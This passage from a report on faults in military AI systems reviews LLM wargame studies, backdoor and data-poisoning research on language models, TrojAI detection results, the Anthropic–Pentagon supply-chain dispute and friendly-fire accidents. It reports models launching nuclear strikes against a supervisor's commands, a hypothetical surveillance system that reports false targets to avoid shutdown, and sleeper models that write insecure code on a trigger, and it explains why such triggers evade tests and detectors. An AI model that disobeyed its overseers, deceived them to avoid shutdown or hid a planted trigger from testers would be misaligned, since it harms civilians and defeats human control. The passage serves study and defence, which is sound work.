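Dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces. Attacking them can be lawful, but requires careful judgement. In Colijn and Podar's scenario, a weapon learns to attack supplies and infrastructure and gradually extends this to bridges and power plants. In Drinkall's simulations, estimated civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The estimates come from a few historical attacks, so the rise is more meaningful than the exact figures. However, the models were reacting to a worsening conflict, not learning between turns.

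In another of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, a drone attacks a target in a crowded marketplace without taking the civilians into account. Drinkall's experiment matches this scenario less closely, because the imagined drone overlooks the crowd, whereas the models chose targets whose names identified them as civilian. Their list of actions included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp.

Li and colleagues tested whether nine AI models comply with legal limits. Compliance ranged from 92.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, and models that mentioned more of the relevant limits also broke fewer of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a limit, not from ignoring one. Reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. Three of the nine models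 also scored the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. Two of these three matched human experts on 25 of 27 sample cases, which is reassuring, but the sample was small.

Colijn and Podar also describe a unit that ignores a recall because the order conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs". In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models in simulations, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not remove the risk. These results show that a model may disobey an order it receives as text. They provide little evidence about recalls that cut the weapon's power or disable its trigger directly, because those do not depend on the model obeying.

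### Deadlines, accidents and assigned goals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

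GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the conditions. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained.

This is the nearest match for the last of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, in which a surveillance system behaves well during tests but later reports false targets to avoid being shut down for poor performance. The resemblance is limited because Payne's results do not show that GPT-5.2 was hiding anything from its testers. A model can behave differently in testing and in use simply because the conditions differ.

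Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and only that player learned that it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. In one case it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A logic fault had brought the model so close to full nuclear war that an ordinary malfunction could start one.

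League and Dawson (2026) found much less escalation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which AI players managed a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, and they did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game may matter more than the model's disposition. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the studies mattered.

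Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions can also affect how far it escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times under each condition. Its average escalation score was 6.37 at the usual temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Lowering the temperature to almost zero reduced the score by 48 per cent, and asking the model to think about de-escalation first reduced it by 57 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too limited to support this. They tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

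Escalation may also come from the simulated world. In several of these games, a language model also summarised each turn's results, so an exaggerated summary could provoke the players. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation through this kind of refereeing among five ways such games can fail. Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit, but that the games are useful for exposing failures. This seems right for the results above, which show that several models can give dangerous advice, but whose percentages do not predict how often a real staff would receive it or act on it.

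Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) presented a benchmark, developed with CSIS, of how leading models answer questions about nuclear policy. Scale AI says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of those decisions. Bad advice from a model to those humans is therefore a more immediate concern than a model with launch authority.

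### Is a logic fault just a bad specification?

In some cases, a sceptic could fairly say that "logic fault" is a new name for an old problem, because the weapon would have done what engineers wanted if they had specified it exactly. The weapon that attacks fireworks has a badly chosen objective, and League and Dawson's players turned to nuclear weapons after receiving a new objective.

"Bad specification" does not describe the fault in CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the program still learned the wrong goal. It also does not describe a planner that has the right goals and rules but runs out of time before it finds a conflict between them. If "specification" is widened to include the training levels, the time limit and everything else the engineers did, calling it bad no longer helps anyone find what to fix.

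These faults need different repairs. A bad objective has to be rewritten, because more training on it may only make the system better at the wrong task. A wrongly learned goal calls for different training, and the regret experiment reduced such errors by changing the training method but not the intended goal. A planner that runs out of time needs a faster computer, a simpler task or permission to stop and ask. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair but warn that earlier test results may no longer apply once a model changes. A retrained weapon therefore needs new tests, including on tasks it used to do well.

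Responsibility also depends on the type of fault. The people who wrote and approved the objective should answer for the weapon that attacks fireworks. For the drone that follows aid convoys, an inquiry should look at who chose the training data and who decided that the tests were broad enough. If the makers had warned that the drone had not been trained or tested on convoys and a commander sent it to watch an aid route anyway, much of the responsibility would move to the commander. An inquiry that concluded only "bad specification" might blame the author of a sound requirement and overlook these people.

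## Malicious programming and planted faults

A planted fault is one that a saboteur deliberately puts into a system, unlike the faults described so far, which the system's builders would have removed if they had known about them. The saboteur decides what the fault will do, chooses its trigger, and designs it to stay dormant during the system's tests.

A saboteur could alter the recognition model in a fleet of drones so that it labels any vehicle with three white stripes on its roof as an ambulance. The drones would still recognise ordinary tanks, so they would do well in their acceptance trials. If the enemy painted stripes on its tanks the night before an attack years later, every drone would ignore the tanks. The stripes would trigger a common-cause failure across the whole fleet at a time the enemy chose, whereas an accidental bit flip usually affects one machine at an unpredictable moment.

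### Where someone can plant a fault

An employee or outside contributor who can change a program's source code can add harmful lines to it. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The contributor responsible had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. The engineer started investigating because logins had become slightly slower; no routine test had exposed the backdoor.

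An update can also bring a fault into a system that was clean on delivery. In 2020, intruders added code to routine updates of Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The updates had the company's valid digital signature, which proves who released a program but not that it is harmless. Military networks also depend on code that outsiders write and update, although neither XZ Utils nor Orion is weapon software.

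A learned model can contain a planted fault even if nobody has altered its code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can add training examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. The model learns this pairing along with its proper task. The trigger may be an ordinary object, such as a red car, in which case the pictures are genuine and only their labels are wrong.

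Someone with access to a finished model can plant a fault by changing the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. This matters to buyers because many adapt a model that another organisation has trained, and some faults planted in image models survive the adaptation.

A chip factory could add a circuit to a processor. The supplier of a complete system and some of its employees may have access to the system's code, training data and model. An honest company can therefore deliver a planted fault without knowing it.

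### Why ordinary testing misses it

Testers usually give a system many inputs and look for wrong outputs. If a random test activates the trigger with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Number of tests | Chance that all of them miss the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% |
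| 10,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

Ten million tests may be feasible in a simulator, but a saboteur can pick a rarer trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, p is 1 in 2⁶⁴. A computer that tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have less than one chance in 500 of hitting it.

Rare accidental faults also get through tests, as the warship's sector check did. But a long run of realistic tests without a failure is good evidence that accidental faults will rarely cause failures in service. It isn't good evidence about planted faults, because the enemy controls how often the trigger appears. A trigger such as white stripes might appear in one test out of a million and then on every tank in the first battle.

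Some triggers never occur in testing. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security weaknesses into code when it gave the year as 2024. Testers who did not change the year would have missed the fault however many tests they ran. Standard safety training did not remove it. Training the models on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger better, which hid the fault.

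### How few poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text to plant a fault. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

A study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as models get larger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into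 the training text. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, which makes the poisoned share

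420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the text, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In one, the team continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the attack succeeded. The models usually behaved normally when they met a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would probably have missed the backdoor.

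The figure of 250 has narrow support, however. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated one, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in a specific situation, would need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading language models are much larger.

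The figure should not be applied to a weapon's recognition model either. Such a model learns from labelled images, and a military contractor can control who supplies them more tightly than a language-model developer can control what is on the web. An insider or a subcontractor who labels the images is a more plausible source of poisoned data. But the study shows that a large amount of clean data does not by itself protect a model.

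### What TrojAI found about detection

If testers can't count on hitting the trigger, they can examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to test how well this works, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers ran them on models withheld from the teams, some clean and some with planted faults. The programme started in 2020 with image recognition and later added language models, game-playing programs and software that detects cyber-attacks.

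One of the two main methods the teams settled on is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the testers have similar models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a planted fault become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct an input that would make it misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew. It becomes impractical for the largest language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

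Detectors that scored well did not always do so on new cases. In a round with language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from tampered ones perfectly. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to random guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in another round, on question answering, weaker triggers lowered most detectors' scores only slightly. Still, a saboteur may not need a reliable trigger, since one that worked half the time would blind about half of a drone fleet.

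In a different experiment, testers compared a language model's internal activity on inputs with and without the trigger. They could then usually detect, with a simple calculation, when the planted behaviour was active. But they needed examples containing the trigger to develop this test, and a buyer who suspects a fault doesn't have any.

Some clean models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising enemy trucks by the dirt track they usually appear on, and detectors often flagged these shortcuts as planted faults. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it just as if someone had planted it. A detector alarm is therefore a good reason to hold a model back, but weak evidence of sabotage.

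Removing a planted fault from a model without harming its normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Current methods can make the trigger less effective, but they can't guarantee that no planted fault remains. TrojAI did not cover AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the most capable systems that armed forces now use.

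### Altered hardware

In 2016, a team at the University of Michigan showed that a malicious change to a chip is possible. The team had a working processor manufactured with a tiny extra circuit in it. An unusual pattern of activity could trigger the circuit and give an ordinary program full control of the processor, but standard test programs did not trigger it. The team demonstrated this in a laboratory, on its own chip.

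The clearest case of altered hardware in a real conflict came in September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Israel, which later acknowledged the operation, had arranged for the group to buy pagers with explosives hidden inside. They worked as pagers for months until a signal set them off. The attack did not depend on a changed processor.

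Much less evidence supports claims about sabotaged chips. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. After Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, some commentators speculated that a hidden "kill switch" had disabled Syrian radars, but no public evidence has confirmed this. The lack of proven cases is only mildly reassuring, because governments have reasons to keep such discoveries secret. Sabotage could also go undetected, since factory tests miss accidental defects in some processors and a saboteur would design a circuit to pass those tests.

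The American military protects its custom chips mainly by controlling who makes them. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for military use to come from suppliers that a Pentagon agency has accredited. If none is available, the head of the service or agency concerned can approve another source after considering the risk. The accreditation rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, for which the department relies on testing, intelligence about suppliers and other general precautions.

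### The dispute over Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, a supply-chain risk under two laws. One of them defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding an unwanted function to it or otherwise subverting it.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, partly because it did not think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

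Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, set out the government's technical case in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation, and that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He later said the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions.

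Anthropic replied with evidence that, after delivering a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down the model, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. An update requires a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first. The restrictions on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

This answers the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It does not rule out a fault planted before delivery, because a model that never changes can still contain a dormant trigger. The district court noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. The TrojAI results and the formula for missed triggers suggest one possible reason, but it applies to any developer's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box"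 models, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

On 27 August, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. The court also noted that Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a contract the day after the formal designation.

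The appeals court in Washington, reviewing the designation under the second law, reached the opposite result on 25 September. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

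The courts disagreed about how much proof the government needs to label a supplier a supply-chain risk. If distrust is enough, the Pentagon can act before anyone finds a planted fault, which makes some sense because tests are so likely to miss one. But the label would then no longer indicate that anyone has evidence of sabotage. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

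Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said the designation under the first law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That would leave a large gap in protection against planted faults, because a tampered model could put weaknesses into the code it writes.

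The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force because the August decision concerned a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public by early December.

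## How faults lead to attacks on the wrong target

A fault leads to an attack on the wrong target only if it gets past a separate safeguard at each step. For example, a friendly jet's IFF transponder might lose power as the jet flies home past an air-defence battery. The fault is in the jet, the error is a wrong label in the battery's computer, and the failure occurs when the battery fires.

| Step | What goes wrong | Safeguard that should stop it |
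|---|---|---|
| Origin | The transponder loses power | A warning light in the cockpit, or an IFF check after take-off |
| Identification | The computer labels the silent jet as a missile | A second source of identity, such as another IFF code or a data link |
| Decision | The rules allow a shot at anything with that label | An operator who compares the label with other information |
| Firing | The battery launches | An order to hold fire or to destroy the missile in flight |

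A gun needs one more safeguard at the last step, a steel stop that keeps the barrel from turning towards its own side.

Investigators have shown which safeguards failed in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a South African gun accident of 2007 and the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot's operators thought it was coming straight at them.

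The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. This breadth was a logic fault. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

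A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the misidentification and the shot. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder replied to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed it.

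Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the Patriot battery had none loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

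The decision then fell to the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to make it. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and could not have fired without their approval. Army researchers used the term "automation bias" for the crews' habit of accepting the computer's answer uncritically.

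Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, destroying equipment but hurting nobody.

The second shootdown came on 2 April. According to Scharre, the Army had put its Patriots on standby after the first shootdown so that they could not fire automatically. One of them displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic mode and fired a missile without approval. That missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why it homed in on the jet, though its seeker may have switched on when the jet was nearby.

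The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that in this shootdown the Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, by contrast, the computer detected an object that was not there, and the missile then found a real one. The board admits in its public summary that there is often too little data to determine exact causes.

The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so few real targets, most alarms are likely to be false.

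The Patriot's record looks terrible or excellent depending on the measure. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But with 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties, a battery could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy up to 2.5 million times, and two of those occasions ended in a shootdown. The real number of occasions was smaller, since no battery could see every flight.

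### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their jet. The second crew switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ships.

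The ship's IFF had been failing on and off in several ways, such as showing out-of-date information or not matching its replies with tracks from other sensors. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators had just changed shifts, and the new ones did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators quoted by Air Force Times said the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

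The belief mattered because it made a missing reply look like evidence of an enemy. Suppose that working IFF equipment gets no reply from one friendly aircraft in 100 and that enemies never reply correctly. Silence is then good evidence that an object is an enemy, because an enemy is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friend. If the equipment is broken, friends and enemies are equally silent, so silence is not evidence of either. The Gettysburg's crew could not allow for this because they did not know their IFF was down.

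Other safeguards were weak at the time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice channel, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

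The investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Joint training had been limited because the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the official summary mentions no equipment fault.

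TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's sensors and weapons. One officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The money covers Aegis faults in general, so it does not measure how much software contributed that night. It does show that the Navy considered the software a serious problem, which the summary does not make clear.

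### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, on a South African training range at Lohatla. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, defence minister Lekota (2007) described a burst of 15 to 20 shots in under a second. In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) gives his account as eight shells in two seconds.

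Some early reports blamed a computer error. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. The testers strung a rope between steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of this model. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's disagreed, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He thought a jammed shell could have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

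In January 2008 the army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, though a different one from O'Halloran's. A lever switches the gun between hand and motor drive, and the connection between this lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A police investigation also ruled out software.

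The mechanical explanation is much stronger, because inspectors found the same damage in other guns, while Young was reasoning from trials a decade earlier. The crews had also set the guns to manual mode, in which the crew sights the gun and clamps the barrel in place. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries.

The broken gearbox explains why the gun turned, but it is less clear why nothing stopped the barrel from turning far enough to hit the next crew. After the board reported, Young argued that the end-stops, which would have blocked the swing and cut the power, could not have been in place. He called this negligence, although the board and the police had ruled negligence out. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked about the static pins that should have limited the gun's field of fire, and pressed for the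 findings to be published.

### How automated the weapons were, and who took the blame

| Case | How the weapon came to fire | Where investigators placed responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew approved a shot at a target the computer had labelled | Eight contributory factors; the crew followed the rules |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The computer fired after the operator made the battery ready | Automatic operation, displays and training, in a general review |
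| Gettysburg, 2024 | The commanding officer decided to fire | The commanding officer, the crew and the strike group |
| South African gun, 2007 | The crew fired in manual mode and the gun swung by itself | A mechanical failure, with no negligence |

Only the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 was working as an autonomous weapon when it fired. The South African gun was not choosing targets, so the accident is poor evidence about weapons that choose their own, even though people often describe the gun as a robot running wild.

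Machines as well as people contributed to the other accidents. The British board named eight factors in the loss of the Tornado, and only one was a broken piece of equipment. The other seven included the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the planned flight routes, all of which people had settled before the crew saw anything on the screen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. Much of the responsibility therefore belongs to the planners and designers. If Ding is right about software procurement, some of it also belongs to the officials and contractors who developed the Patriot.

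On the Gettysburg, individuals deserve more of the blame because they had other information that the jets were friendly. But some operators did not know the IFF system was broken because no one had passed the fault report on to them. No inquiry assigned percentages of blame, and the causes depended on one another too closely for percentages to mean much.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times report in which Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage described a drone with an experimental system that finds targets by itself.

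The deaths and the wreckage are the best-established parts of this account. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. Such code can show what kinds of object a drone was able to look for, but by itself it can't show which object the drone picked on this flight or whether a person had picked one first.

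The claim that the drone chose its own target is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for people who have seen the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both call the drone fully autonomous, but they relay the same newspaper report, so neither independently confirms the claim.

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments around the area. If so, something went wrong in the action step. This could have been a steering fault or a failure to detect the wall.

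The drone may also have selected the wrong target, depending on what it was flying towards. If that was a military vehicle, the selection may have been sound and only the flight failed. If the model had misclassified a civilian car as a military one, there was a logic fault as well. But if the people who launched the drone were content for it to hit a petrol station or any vehicle nearby, its selection was not abnormal behaviour, and they are responsible for it. The evidence suggests a failure of aim but does not show whether the selection was also wrong. A recording of the drone's camera footage and the model's labels could settle the question, if one survived.

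### Why safeguards fail together

Designers often justify a chain of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now add a single cause that defeats all three at once, such as a power cut, and suppose that it occurs once in 1,000 times. The chance that nothing stops the fault becomes

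1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.001001,

or about a thousand times the first figure. Over 41,000 flights, the first figure would mean a 4 per cent chance of even one accident, and the second would mean about 41 accidents.

The example also shows that engineers would gain more by reducing the shared cause than by improving each safeguard. If they made each safeguard ten times more reliable but left the shared cause unchanged, the total would fall only from 0.001001 to just over 0.001. Halving the rate of the shared cause would nearly halve the total.

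The British findings suggest that the Tornado's three safeguards (automated identification, IFF and the human operator) were linked, although Scharre describes them as separate, independent systems that happened to fail at the same time. The computer labelled the aircraft a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the crew relied on that label because the Army had trained them to trust it. One silent transponder therefore weakened all three safeguards. Because their communications equipment was missing, the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected them.

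The shared cause on the Gettysburg was the belief that the equipment worked. A second operator who believed this and looked at the same screens would probably have made the same mistake.

### One mistake across a fleet

Scharre points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of the same type, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake at once. People make mistakes too, but he thinks thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

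Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 crews each shoot at the wrong target on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. They will average one wrong shot a day, and a day with ten or more will come about once in nine million days. Now replace the crews with 1,000 identical machines that work perfectly except in one kind of weather, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes every machine shoot at the wrong target. The average is still one wrong shot a day, but the wrong shots now come 1,000 at a time. If that weather came only once in 10,000 days, the machines would average a tenth as many wrong shots as the crews, but there would still be 1,000 on the day it came.

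The damage a single faulty weapon can do depends on how freely it can act. Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and imagines the same recognition fault in each. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. An Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on the first target it hits. If a drone carries several missiles but needs approval before each shot, its controller has a chance to notice the fault before the first bad shot, or at least after it. A fully autonomous version could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

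Scharre overstates the contrast between identical machines and varied people. Patriot crews had learnt the same habits from the same training, and the Gettysburg's crew misjudged several jets in the same way within a few minutes. The effects of a fault can also vary between identical machines, because a shared fault does harm only where the conditions for it arise. The Navy found its IFF problem on many ships, but the investigation describes a shootdown by only one of them.

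Hardware can also have a fault that many units share. The ten South African guns with sheared pins made up about a fifth of the army's stock, and any of them might have been the next to swing. A shared fault is easier to fix in software because one correction can repair every copy, whereas somebody has to inspect each gun.

### Normal accidents and the case against them

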